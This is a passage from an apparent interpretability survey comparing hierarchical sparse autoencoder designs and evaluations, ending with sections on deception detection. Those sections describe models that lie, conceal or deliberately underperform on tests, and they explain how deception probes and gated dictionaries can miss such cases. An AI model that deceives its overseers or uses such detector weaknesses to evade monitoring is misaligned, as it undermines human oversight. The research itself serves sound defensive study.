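The H-SAE has two levels, and its sublatents work in a reduced space. In the Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues, parents and children are ordinary latents, and the tree can be deeper. Let f_c be the value that the encoder computes for a child latent. Its final value is

f*_c = f_c if f*_p > 0, and 0 otherwise

where f*_p is the final value of its parent. The rule applies at every level, so one silent latent silences all its descendants. The main version has 24,576 latents in four layers of 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752, trained on GPT-2 small. A latent's parent can be in any earlier layer. Latents without a parent hang from an imaginary root that is always on.

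Training combines the usual term for reviving dead latents with a Matryoshka loss, which adds up the errors of the first layer alone, the first two together, and so on. The Matryoshka loss helps exclude parents that fire with a child but are unrelated to it. Suppose the activation is a unit vector representing a child concept, and the parent and child decoder directions are at right angles. If the child matches the concept exactly and the parent is unrelated to it, the lowest possible errors are 1 for the parent alone and 0 for the pair. If each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept, the errors are 0.5 and 0. A loss on the full reconstruction alone would be zero in both cases, so it would not favor the related parent.

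The total drops further, to zero, if the parent completely takes on the child's direction, which Cao and colleagues' proof allows. With several different children, the parent can't match all of them, and it does best when it mainly represents what they share. But the first layer has the same reconstruction task as the inner dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE, so the gate doesn't help prevent hedging.

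A fixed tree would waste latents, because a child under a parent that rarely fires gets almost no training. Cao and colleagues therefore move dead children during training. They add up the reconstruction error on the inputs where each parent fires, then assign children one at a time. Each child goes to the parent with the highest error divided by the number of children it would have after the addition. If three parents have errors of 12, 5 and 2 and there are four children to place, the first parent gets three, the second gets one and the third gets none. The D'Hondt method uses the same arithmetic to divide parliamentary seats among parties.

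Only latents that have not fired for ten million tokens can move. Halfway through training, the remaining dead latents move to the root, where they can fire on any input. Because the allocation depends on error rather than meaning, a child that moves to a new parent learns whatever is left to explain on that parent's inputs, which need not be a subtype of the parent concept.

In a test with four layers, 8 percent of the third layer's latents were dead without reallocation, and almost none were dead with it. Cao and colleagues still list a high number of dead latents as a limitation and attribute it to the rigid gate. Part of the reason may be that the main GPT-2 models used the extra loss for reviving dead latents only at the first layer, while the test used it at every layer. Restricting the loss to the first layer improved reconstruction but left more latents dead.

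Cao and colleagues compared four designs on GPT-2 small at L0 levels from 32 to 80.

| Measure | Tree SAE's result |
|---|---|
| Absorption and splitting | better than TopK, about equal to Matryoshka |
| Merging of independent concepts | much less than TopK, slightly more than Matryoshka |
| Reconstruction | better than TopK and Matryoshka, worse than matching pursuit |
| Errors among parent-child pairs | fewest of the four designs |

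For the last measure, the researchers sampled 100 parents per SAE and checked whether each proposed child met both activation coverage and the reconstruction condition. The gate guarantees that a Tree SAE's stored links meet the coverage requirement, though some still failed the reconstruction condition. The Tree SAE also scored well ahead when the researchers ignored its stored links and searched for pairs by comparing when latents fire. The stored links were only slightly more reliable than the pairs found this way, so most of the advantage seems to come from how training shapes the latents rather than from having a record of the links.

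At 6,000 latents, the Tree SAE had less absorption and splitting than the Matryoshka SAE, and at 49,000 they were about equal. Absorption has therefore been no worse with a gate than with nesting alone, and the gate's clearest benefit is in finding related pairs.

### Encoding what is left over

The matching pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* relies on the order of encoding rather than on stored links or a gate. It selects latents one at a time, each to match what the earlier ones left unexplained.

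Suppose a dictionary has the directions "animal" = (1, 0, 0), "dog minus animal" = (0, 1, 0) and "wolf minus animal" = (0, 0.8, 0.6). The last two overlap because dogs and wolves are alike. A dog's activation is (3, 2, 0).

| Step | "Animal" | "Dog minus animal" | "Wolf minus animal" | Selected | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.6 | "animal" | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | "dog minus animal" | 0 |
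| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Stopping after one step leaves the coarse description "animal", and the next step refines it. The wolf latent initially matches at 1.6, but the match disappears once the dog latent has explained the same part of the activation. An ordinary encoder computes all three values at once, so it needs a bias or an adjusted encoder row to keep the wolf latent inactive. After each step, the remainder is exactly orthogonal to the latent just selected. It is often nearly orthogonal to the earlier ones too, which fits a geometry where each level adds an orthogonal difference.

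The order is coarse-to-fine only because "animal" is the largest component here. For the activation (1, 2, 0), matching pursuit would select "dog minus animal" first. In Shang and colleagues' measurements, the two components are almost equally long on average, so with real inputs either could often be selected first.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests the method on 20 artificial concepts: 11 parents and nine children, with three of the parents having three children each. Flat SAEs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE avoided this but made siblings point away from each other more than they should. Matching pursuit recovered the levels and the relations between siblings, as long as the siblings did not overlap too much. It also reconstructed activations from four vision models better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents.

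Cao and colleagues compared four designs on GPT-2 small and found that the method from *From Flat to Hierarchical* had the best reconstruction but the worst absorption and splitting, worse even than TopK. Its latents were also harder to interpret. Training may have found many latents that combine a parent with a child and so save a step, which would explain these results, but nobody has tested this. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents the method as a way to study hierarchical structure and doesn't propose it as a better SAE in general.

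### Links without a gate

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) links parent and child latents without a gate. Its feature forest consists of four SAEs trained together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and each SAE reconstructs the activation by itself. Every 5,000 training steps, the method matches each latent to the one in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder row, which becomes its parent. The 20 percent of latents with the weakest matches get no parent.

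A small penalty then ties each parent to its children:

‖f_p d_p − Σ_c f_c d_c‖²

It is lowest when the parent contributes as much as all its children together. Training also replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions 5 percent of the time. A child in this forest therefore represents the whole concept, including the parent's direction, whereas a child in an H-SAE or Tree SAE adds to its parent's contribution.

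Luo and colleagues found a tree on Gemma-2-2B that starts with a latent for references to time. Its children cover the time of day and longer periods, and the next level covers "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of a day such as morning. Parents and children fired together more often than in separately trained SAEs with links added afterwards. Removing the penalty increased the mismatch between parents and children from 21.3 to 29.7 on the paper's measure, while removing the random replacement added only 0.9.

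The largest SAE also did better on absorption, scoring 0.922 compared with 0.844 for a separately trained SAE of the same size (higher is better). At 2,048 latents, the scores were almost the same. The forest was not designed to reduce absorption, and a child can still fire without its parent.

### More than one parent

All of these trees allow a latent only one parent, which is too few for a concept like the forged invoice. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Trees Are Not Enough* that this limit distorts the result. Their adaptive graph SAE gives each latent zero, one or several parents, and chooses the parents as a set instead of adding links one at a time. All the parents in a set must usually be active when the child is, and together they must resemble the child's contribution to the reconstruction. The set must also score better than smaller or alternative sets, and the child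 must improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents provide.

One latent in their Gemma-2-2B dictionary responds to appellants in lawsuits. It has three parents, for appellate language, for forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and for parties to litigation. All three parents were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child fired, and the child fired on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three were active. Judged by its firing pattern, the child is hardly more than the conjunction of its parents, so it resembles a composed latent such as "red triangle". Shen and colleagues address this kind of worry by requiring a child to add something. This child reduced the error by about 6 percent of what it would be with no reconstruction, which is a real contribution for one latent among about 50.

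The graph also guides training. If part of a child's decoder direction points along a parent, training can move that part back:

d_c = δd_p + r

new parent activity = f_p + δf_c

where r is the part specific to the child. This reverses the algebra of absorption. In the toy experiment with soft absorption, the parent latent fired at 0.22 and the child at 1.27, with about 0.61 of the parent's direction in the child's column. The correction gives the parent an activity of 0.22 + 0.61 × 1.27, or almost exactly 1.

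A single round of such corrections on a trained flat SAE reduced measured absorption from 42 to 28 percent. However, the method has to find the parent first, and it requires the parent and child to be active together. Under full absorption the parent never fires when the child does, so the method would miss the pair. It probably finds absorbed pairs mainly where the parent still fires on some of the child's cases.

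Shen and colleagues compared their SAE with others on Gemma-2-2B. They tested whether the parent-child links still held on new text, whether the child added something beyond its parents, and whether a language model given the latents' labels judged the relation meaningful.

| SAE | L0 | Absorption | Single-parent links judged meaningful | Links that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, links added afterwards | 50.0 | 51.4% | 69.1% | 40.6% |
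| Matryoshka, tree added afterwards | 50.0 | 12.7% | 24.3% | 22.4% |
| Feature forest | 50.0 | 10.2% | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Tree SAE | 40.8 | 5.1% | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| Adaptive graph SAE | 50.1 | 9.2% | 76.9% | 69.6% |

The Tree SAE had the least absorption and the fewest valid links, so avoiding absorption does not ensure that the stored hierarchy makes sense. Shen and colleagues say the Tree SAE's lower L0 gave it an advantage on absorption. Earlier tests on the same model found more absorption at lower L0s, so it seems more likely that the lower L0 was a disadvantage.

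The results for links are harder to interpret. The tests on new text and on the child's contribution favour the adaptive graph SAE because they resemble the criteria it uses to select its links. The judgement of meaning is more neutral. When Shen and colleagues searched the flat SAE for links using the same set of possible graphs, it came second on that measure, with 69.1 percent. Much of the gain in meaningful links may therefore come from a better search and not from a new kind of training. The Tree SAE's poor result also conflicts with Cao and colleagues' own finding that it had by far the most valid pairs on GPT-2 small. The two groups used different models and tests, and Grandien and colleagues point out that there are no agreed requirements for a meaningful hierarchy.

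Even in the final graph, 65 percent of the latents had no links. Only 5 percent had more than one parent, though these made up nearly a quarter of the latents with at least one parent.

### The benefits and costs of gating

A gate that lets a child latent fire only when its parent fires removes the child's false alarms outside the parent concept, but it also removes correct detections wherever the parent fails. Suppose a "concealment" latent is a child of a "deception" latent, and a set of transcripts contains 100 cases of concealment. The parent fires on 80 of them. Without the gate, the child would fire on 90 of them and also on 30 harmless transcripts, three of which activate the parent too. If the two latents miss cases independently, the gate reduces false alarms from 30 to 3 and correct detections from 90 to about 72.

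| | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of concealment on which the child fires | 90 | 72 |
| Harmless transcripts on which the child fires | 30 | 3 |
| Child's precision | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Child's recall | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Cases on which the parent or the child fires | 98 | 80 |

The last row is the most important for an overseer looking for deception in general. In a flat dictionary, a reviewer who knows which latents are the children can check them too and find some of the cases the parent missed. A gated dictionary makes the children easy to list, but checking them can't find any case the parent missed. Real latents probably tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the ungated total would be below 98, but it can't be lower than 90 in this example.

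A gate also hides evidence that the parent latent misses cases. In the ungated feature forest, if a "concealment" latent fires when "deception" does not, the parent may have a gap. With a gate, the child can fire only when the parent does, so every stored pair has perfect coverage no matter how many cases the parent misses.

One could try to bypass the gate by reading the child's value before gating. The Tree SAE's encoder already computes this value, and an H-SAE could use extra compute to run the small SAEs of inactive parents. But the reconstruction loss trains a child only on inputs where its parent is active. A latent that has learned to tell concealment from other kinds of deception might respond to almost anything when no deception is present, so its value on those inputs would need separate testing.

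This dependence is a bigger problem for deeper latents. If a latent in the fourth layer has three ancestors that each fire on 90 percent of its cases, and their misses are independent, it can fire on at most 73 percent of them. Unrelated latents can also keep a parent from firing. An H-SAE keeps only the 32 strongest top-level latents, so if the "deception" latent responds to a faint sign of deception but ranks 33rd on a token about many other things, neither it nor any of its sublatents will fire.

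Training somewhat discourages such misses, because useful children can't reduce the error when their parent is inactive. But any parent activation above zero opens the gate, so a parent can enable its children by activating weakly on inputs that have little to do with its concept. This may be why the Tree SAE latent for expressions of time was weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". A higher threshold would exclude such weak activations, but it would also disable the children on inputs where the parent's concept is present but its activation is weak.

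Cao and colleagues suggest a softer gate to reduce the number of dead latents. If such a gate lowered a child's value when the parent is inactive, instead of setting it to zero, a strong child could still register in cases where the parent should have been active but wasn't. But some of the false alarms would return.

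## Testing whether a learned hierarchy is meaningful

Researchers who design hierarchical SAEs have mostly tested their own methods, each using different scores and a few well-chosen examples. In 2026, Grandien and colleagues, who had designed none of these methods, trained six types of SAE on the same image data and scored them in the same way. The SAEs decomposed the outputs of two image encoders, CLIP (trained on images with captions) and DINOv2 (trained on images alone). They also decomposed activations of the multimodal model Gemma-4 E2B at the positions that hold parts of an image, with no text in the prompt. Because the study used only images, applying its results to text, or to a concept like deception, is an inference.

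### Seven requirements

In this comparison, a hierarchy is a graph of links from broader latents to narrower ones, and a latent can have several parents. Grandien and colleagues list seven requirements for a meaningful hierarchy and illustrate them with "tennis" and its children "tennis racket" and "tennis serve".

| Requirement | In the tennis example |
|---|---|
| Interpretable nodes | A person can recognise what each latent stands for |
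| Children more specific than parents | "Tennis racket" is narrower than "tennis" |
| Similar siblings | Rackets and serves both have to do with tennis |
| Child implies parent | "Tennis" fires on every image on which "tennis racket" fires |
| Parent at least as strong as child | Strong evidence of a serve comes with equally strong evidence of tennis |
| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" fires, one of its children usually fires too |
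| Correlated strengths | "Tennis" fires more strongly when its children do |

This is looser than strict nesting, since a racket is not a kind of tennis and the racket in the picture may be for squash. Grandien and colleagues therefore expect the strength requirements to hold on average, not for every image.

None of their scores needs human labels. To measure how specific a latent is, they compute how similar the images that activate it are to one another, according to an image encoder, with more weight on strong activations. A child counts as more specific if it scores higher than its parent. The score for "child implies parent" is the coverage formula used earlier to find pairs in a dictionary:

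implication(p, c) = P(p fires | c fires)

For correlated strengths, they compare the parent's activation a_p with that of its strongest child:

correlation(p) = ρ(a_p, max a_c), over inputs on which at least one child fires

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two activations put the inputs in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

### Soft absorption

In hard absorption, the parent latent does not fire when the child fires. In soft absorption, which Chanin and colleagues had seen in toy models, the parent still fires, but too weakly.

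Suppose the concept "tennis" is present in four images at strengths 3.0, 3.2, 3.1 and 3.3, and the concept "racket" at strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two concepts' directions are at right angles. In a faithful dictionary, each latent's activation equals the strength of its own concept. In the dictionary with soft absorption, the racket latent's decoder column is 0.8 times the racket direction plus 0.6 times the tennis direction.

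| Image | Faithful: tennis | Faithful: racket | Absorbed: tennis | Absorbed: racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2 | 1.70 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.85 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 4 | 0.30 | 5.00 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every image exactly with two active latents, and both have an implication score of 1. But the correlation falls from 0.8 to −1, and the share of images on which the parent is at least as strong as the child falls from three quarters to one quarter.

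A method that prevents hard absorption can still leave soft absorption in place. A TopK limit counts active latents, so a tennis latent takes up one place whether its activation is 0.30 or 3.3, although at 0.30 it is more likely to drop out of the top k on a crowded image. A gate only requires the parent's activation to be above zero. The H-SAE does not keep a sublatent's output orthogonal to its parent's direction, and the loss term that discourages a weak parent has only a tenth of the weight of the main one. Nested dictionaries penalise a weakened parent, but only if a boundary separates it from its child. In the version that Grandien and colleagues trained, just over half of the latents were in the last block, with no boundary between them.

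The correlation score measures this only indirectly. If tennis and racket always had the same strength, the absorbed tennis latent would keep a quarter of its proper activation on every image, yet the correlation would be 1. A faithful dictionary can also score badly, because a close-up of a racket is strong evidence of a racket but may show little else of tennis.

### Hierarchies in six kinds of SAE

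The six types were a plain TopK SAE, the H-SAE, the matching pursuit SAE, the EWG-SAE with its unequal sparsity penalties, and two Matryoshka SAEs. One Matryoshka SAE nests dictionaries of different sizes, as Bussmann and colleagues proposed. The other, from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), nests levels of sparsity, so it has to reconstruct the input from its k strongest latents for several values of k at once.

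Only the H-SAE stores its own links between parent and child latents. For the other dictionaries, Grandien and colleagues used the method from *CFM*, which links a child to a parent if the parent is active for at least 90 percent of the child's total activation. They then removed very small families and latents with hundreds of children. Each dictionary had about 6,144 latents, and they kept the 64 strongest per input for the evaluation. The table shows the average results for CLIP over three training runs.

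| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents with children | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

A fully absorbed pair can't appear in such a graph, because the parent doesn't activate on the child's inputs. Hard absorption therefore shows up as missing links, and the scores cover only the pairs without it.

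Even so, about a third of the plain TopK SAE's latents were part of the hierarchy graph, with children that were clearly more specific than their parents and similar to their siblings. The strengths were much less consistent, and parents often fired without any of their children. Nearly all of its hierarchy had two levels, as did the hierarchies from the other methods except nested sparsity.

Nesting by size improved the behaviour of parents and children somewhat, but the latents were mostly broad, with no clear difference in specificity between the two levels. Nesting by sparsity did better. Specific latents fired consistently with general ones, and some families were several levels deep, such as birds, then chickens, then roosters, hens and eggs. (The bird family also included angels, presumably because of their wings.)

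Part of this depth may come from near-duplicates. About 1,700 of the 3,341 latents had a sibling that fired with them on more than half of the inputs that activated either one. Two copies of the same latent imply each other, have correlated strengths and often refine each other, so duplicates raise several scores without adding a level of meaning. The gap in specificity was also clear only between the first and second levels.

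In the H-SAE, parents and children fire together by design, but their activation strengths were poorly correlated, and the children were hardly ever more specific than their parents. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no evident connection to either. The images that activated one child most strongly had nothing recognisable in common. The EWG-SAE was no better than plain TopK and often slightly worse.

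Soft absorption was common everywhere. The average correlation was positive for every method that produced a graph, but each method had many families in which the parent weakened as its children grew stronger. The methods' relative results were similar on all three image models, which Grandien and colleagues take as a sign that the difficulty comes from how SAEs are trained rather than from the activations.

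### Differences from the designers' results

Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same CLIP encoder and training images, and said that their SAE learns "a natural hierarchy of features". As evidence, they showed that reconstruction improves steadily as more latents are used. This makes the SAE usable at many levels of sparsity, but the concepts that later latents represent need not be kinds of the concepts that earlier ones represent. One version left only 0.7 percent of the variance unexplained, but it relied on a dense code, with about 1,050 of 6,144 latents active. When Grandien and colleagues kept only the 64 strongest latents, they measured 11.2 percent unexplained variance on other images, about the same as for a TopK SAE.

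The density may also explain why nesting by sparsity did well here. Nesting by sparsity should encourage absorption if it starts from a single active latent, but the version in the comparison started at 64 and went up to all 6,144, so there was much less pressure to use few latents. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents and children could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

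The H-SAE that Muchane and colleagues trained on text had up to about 16,000 top-level latents, of which 32, or 0.2 percent, were active at a time. The version in the comparison had only 361, so 32 active latents were 9 percent of the top level, and each had to cover a much wider range of inputs. Muchane and colleagues also illustrated their hierarchies with cases in which a sublatent fires strongly, while Grandien and colleagues averaged over all the sublatents. Good examples and poor averages can both be accurate, because most sublatents may fire weakly even when a few fire strongly. This happened in a small test on Gemma's output vectors, where "Chicago" was one of the exceptions and strongly activated a Midwestern sublatent under a latent for US states.

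Li and Ren presented the EWG-SAE as a way to resolve absorption in cases like "starts with S" and "short". Grandien and colleagues did not run that spelling test, and their version grouped the latents differently and rescaled the penalties. Their result therefore does not directly refute Li and Ren's claim, but it also does not support the idea that unequal penalties produce better hierarchies.

In their toy model, Bussmann and colleagues adjusted the sparsity of the Matryoshka SAE to match the true average of 1.23 active concepts per input, a figure nobody knows for a real model. Their main language-model dictionary had 2,048 latents in its innermost block, compared with 96 in the image version. Those 96 latents had to cover a great deal, which may be why they were so broad.

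The empty graph for matching pursuit is more surprising, since the method in *From Flat to Hierarchical* was designed for concepts whose directions are orthogonal across levels but may overlap within a level. That geometry allows a parent and child to fire together. To get a graph, Grandien and colleagues had to link latents by how similar their activations were where the child fired. In this graph, the parents fired on only 12 percent of their children's inputs, and the child was the more specific latent in 3 percent of links. Yet matching pursuit had by far the best reconstruction, leaving 6 percent of the variance unexplained compared with 11 percent for TopK. Its parents were also stronger than their children in 94 percent of the cases where both fired, so a high score on one requirement can mean little if the others fail.

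Changing the linking rule or the 90 percent threshold affected the size of the graphs but not the main differences between methods. The disagreements with the designers therefore seem to come mostly from the data, the size of the dictionaries and the choice of evidence.

### Hierarchies across training runs

If a hierarchy reflects the model, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find the same hierarchy. The graphs in the comparison were similar in size across runs. The TopK graph, for example, averaged 2,120 latents and varied by only about 42. But graphs of the same size can have different links, and Grandien and colleagues did not check whether the same links recurred.

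A parent-child link can recur across training runs only if both of its latents do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random start. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs. If both latents in a link recurred independently at that rate, they would both be present in about 56 percent of runs, and the link would recur only in those runs where they were still parent and child.

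Latents for rare concepts match less closely across SAEs than latents for common ones. In *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), matched latents from different TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.80. The average was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common. Parent latents fire more often than their children, so the top of a hierarchy is probably more stable across SAEs than the bottom.

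These studies may also overstate how well hierarchies recur. Gerasimov and colleagues counted two latents as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. Shang and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.72 between child and parent concepts, so "dog" in one dictionary could pass as a match for "animal" in another. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked for false matches by comparing when matched latents fire. The median correlation was 0.90, so most matches in their small Pythia model were probably genuine. With 64 active latents, about 64 percent of latents recurred in all three runs, but with 256, only 3 percent did, and most of the dictionary hardly ever fired. Latents with many close neighbours were more likely to recur than isolated ones. This is mildly encouraging for hierarchies, because siblings that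 share a parent's direction are close neighbours.

A family of latents could also reappear in another training run with different members. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even when individual latents don't recur, they span much the same subspace in each run. In their artificial data, 20 concepts shared a plane. The SAEs kept finding that plane, but the latents for the concepts recurred only about a quarter of the time. For a hierarchy, this would mean that "deception" covers the same region in two dictionaries but divides into different kinds in each.

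The closest direct measurement of links comes from attribution graphs, which map how latents in one layer influence those in a later one. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tried to rebuild one run's graph from another's. Matching latents one to one gave a score of 0.22, while treating each latent as a combination of several gave 0.57. Influence between layers differs from nesting, but the result suggests that links may not survive from one run to another even when many latents do.

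The training method can make latents more stable across runs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, 72 percent of latents recurred in nearly every run when one SAE was trained to work at several levels of sparsity, compared with 52 percent for TopK, though reconstruction was slightly worse. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, put all the latents in a strict order and report better consistency than with Matryoshka SAEs.

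### The limits of scores without labels

The specificity score doesn't distinguish broad latents from incoherent ones, because both fire on dissimilar images. This is why the H-SAE's children look more "abstract" than their parents, even though many of them seem to have no clear meaning. Grandien and colleagues checked the score on ImageNet, an image dataset with a known class hierarchy, and it ranked the child as more specific in 94 percent of links. But they used the true class labels in place of activations, so the check included no incoherent latents.

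Similarity between images also depends on the encoder used to measure it. In the CLIP hierarchy, one "pool" latent had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables as children. CLIP learned from captions and places these images close together because the word "pool" applies to all of them, so the group can get a high coherence score when CLIP is used to measure similarity.

The links between parents and children are based on coverage, which Cao and colleagues had already shown to produce unrelated pairs in text. The image graphs also contained some unrelated pairs, such as a parent for birds against an open sky with children for plants and pictures of the moon. Readable labels are weak evidence that a hierarchy is meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and automatic explanations of the latents could still score well.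 Very few of those latents recurred between runs, so measuring stability revealed a problem that the explanation scores did not.

A stricter test is possible when the concept families are already known. Zhang and colleagues took families from WordNet and added each family's shared direction to a language model's activations. This raised the model's scores for words that name the parent category, and subtracting the direction lowered them. Random directions had no such effect.

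## Is deception one concept or several?

WordNet lists kinds of animals and tools, but there is no agreed list of the kinds of deception. It's also unclear whether language models represent deception as a single concept, and a dictionary can split or absorb a broad concept only if the model has one.

A model might have a general direction for deception, with each kind of deception adding more specific features, as "dog" adds to "animal". A detector trained on several kinds would then also catch kinds missing from its training data, though less reliably. Alternatively, lies, omissions and feigned weakness might have little in common inside the model. Each would then need its own detector, and any kind without one would go unnoticed. Or researchers might be detecting something narrower than deception, such as an instruction to lie. Their detector would then fire even when a model tells the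 truth despite the instruction, and would miss a model that deceives without being told to.

### Hard cases

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to hide or invent facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Lying is narrower, and in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use a common definition of a lie as a false statement by a model that believes it to be false.

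| Case | Deception | Lie | Instruction to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lie about a burnt cake | yes | yes | no |
| Bluff: a guess, presented as certain, that happens to be right | yes, about the model's confidence | no | no |
| Leaving out a known defect | yes | no | no |
| Playing a flat-earther on request | disputed | disputed | no, only to play a part |
| Sincere error | no | no | no |
| True answer despite an order to lie | no | no | yes |

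Researchers disagree about whether a false statement made in role-play is a lie. The model may sincerely adopt the character's belief, in which case Cooney and colleagues would not count the statement as a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its usual assistant self, because users read the same falsehood either way. Two detectors could therefore give different results for a model playing a flat-earther, and each could be correct by its own definition.

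Sincere errors seem to differ from lies inside a model. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, activations for sincere errors are closer to those for true answers than activations for lies are. But in that comparison, the model lied only when told to, so the difference may partly reflect the instruction. The paper also steers the model between white and malicious lies, and between omissions and false statements. Its method assumes that each pair forms two ends of one line, so successful steering doesn't show how these kinds of deception are related.

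*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI deception team, 2026) gives a reason to expect different kinds of deception to share a representation. A model that deceives only when it is unlikely to be caught has to keep track of both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. This argument is plausible for long-running schemes but weaker for white lies, and it doesn't apply to a model that has merely learned to answer "no" to one question.

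### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested whether one deception detector is enough for Gemma 2 9B. They used instruction-pair probes, which are linear probes trained on a pair of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. The model reads the same factual statement after each instruction, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction was given. The researchers ignored the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

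They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception from a taxonomy of human deception. The bluffing prompt, for example, tells the model to sound certain when it isn't. Their baseline was a generic pair that tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. They tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses, including cases where it lied under pressure, argued for a falsehood or deliberately did badly on a test.

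The score is again the ROC-AUC, or AUC for short, where 0.5 is chance.

| Probe | Mean AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic baseline | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate responses | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The gain from choosing a probe for each dataset varied widely. On a game in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood, the baseline had an AUC of 0.984, and the best probe added 0.001. On questions about known facts under pressure to lie, the AUC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, which accounts for almost a third of the average gain across datasets. But an AUC of 0.374 means the baseline usually ranks honest and deceptive responses the wrong way round. Reversing its scores would give 0.626, so about three quarters of the improvement on this dataset could come from getting the sign right.

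The 0.797 is a ceiling for these 16 probes because the researchers used each dataset's labels to choose its probe. An overseer wouldn't have those labels, so couldn't choose probes this way in deployment. Picking the best probe after seeing the scores can also inflate the result by chance. On the smallest dataset, which has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, the best of 16 independent, useless probes would score about 0.64 on average. The inflation here is probably much smaller, because the real probes are highly correlated and most of the datasets are larger.

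To check whether the best probes had won by luck, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent by chance. The choice is therefore fairly stable, but it requires labelled examples. Someone with labelled examples could instead train a probe on them directly. Such probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, though they may partly rely on quirks of each dataset.

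A further test used an artificial dataset for each kind of deception, so the kind was known in advance. The matching probe beat the baseline in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in eight, compared with the three expected if the 16 probes were ranked at random. Knowing the kind of deception helps, but it often doesn't identify the best probe. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many of the other probes also did well, which Natarajan and colleagues take as a sign of a shared signal for deceptive intent. However, the model had been prompted to deceive in each of these particular ways. The test shows that a probe for an instruction can detect the same instruction in other words, which is easier than detecting deception that nobody requested.

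The researchers also trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, training facts, layers and choices of tokens. The prompt explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUC, the layer 2.7 percent and the facts 2.5 percent. The prompt's share was 71.0 percent in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers conclude that the probes detect kinds of deceptive intent, and advise organisations to match their probes to the deception they are most worried about. But the prompt would matter just as much if training on each one made the probe detect a different irrelevant cue.

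The correlations between the probes' scores raise the same doubt.

| Group of probes with similar scores | Correlation within group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
| Counterfeiting | alone |

The groups look like branches of one family, but they don't match what we would expect if the probes measured kinds of deception. Forgery and counterfeiting are in different groups, even though both prompts ask for made-up evidence, and forgery is grouped with white lies.

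### What the probes may have learned instead

In this training method, the label records only which instruction the model received, because the statement is the same under both. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calculates how often such a label agrees with the one an overseer wants, which is whether the model lied. If the two instructions are equally common, the agreement is

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

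where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. If the model lies 5 percent of the time under the honest instruction and 60 percent under the deceptive one, the labels agree on 77.5 percent of cases. If it lies equally often under both, they agree on half, which is no better than guessing. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no answer at all, so none could be a lie. Probes could still separate the two instructions.

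His main experiment shows how a probe for truth can end up reversed. A version of Gemma 2 9B learned to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for, so a probe trained only on allies could be measuring either. On rivals, that probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth, because its ranking followed the answer the task called for. A probe trained on both groups scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the activations still encoded the truth.

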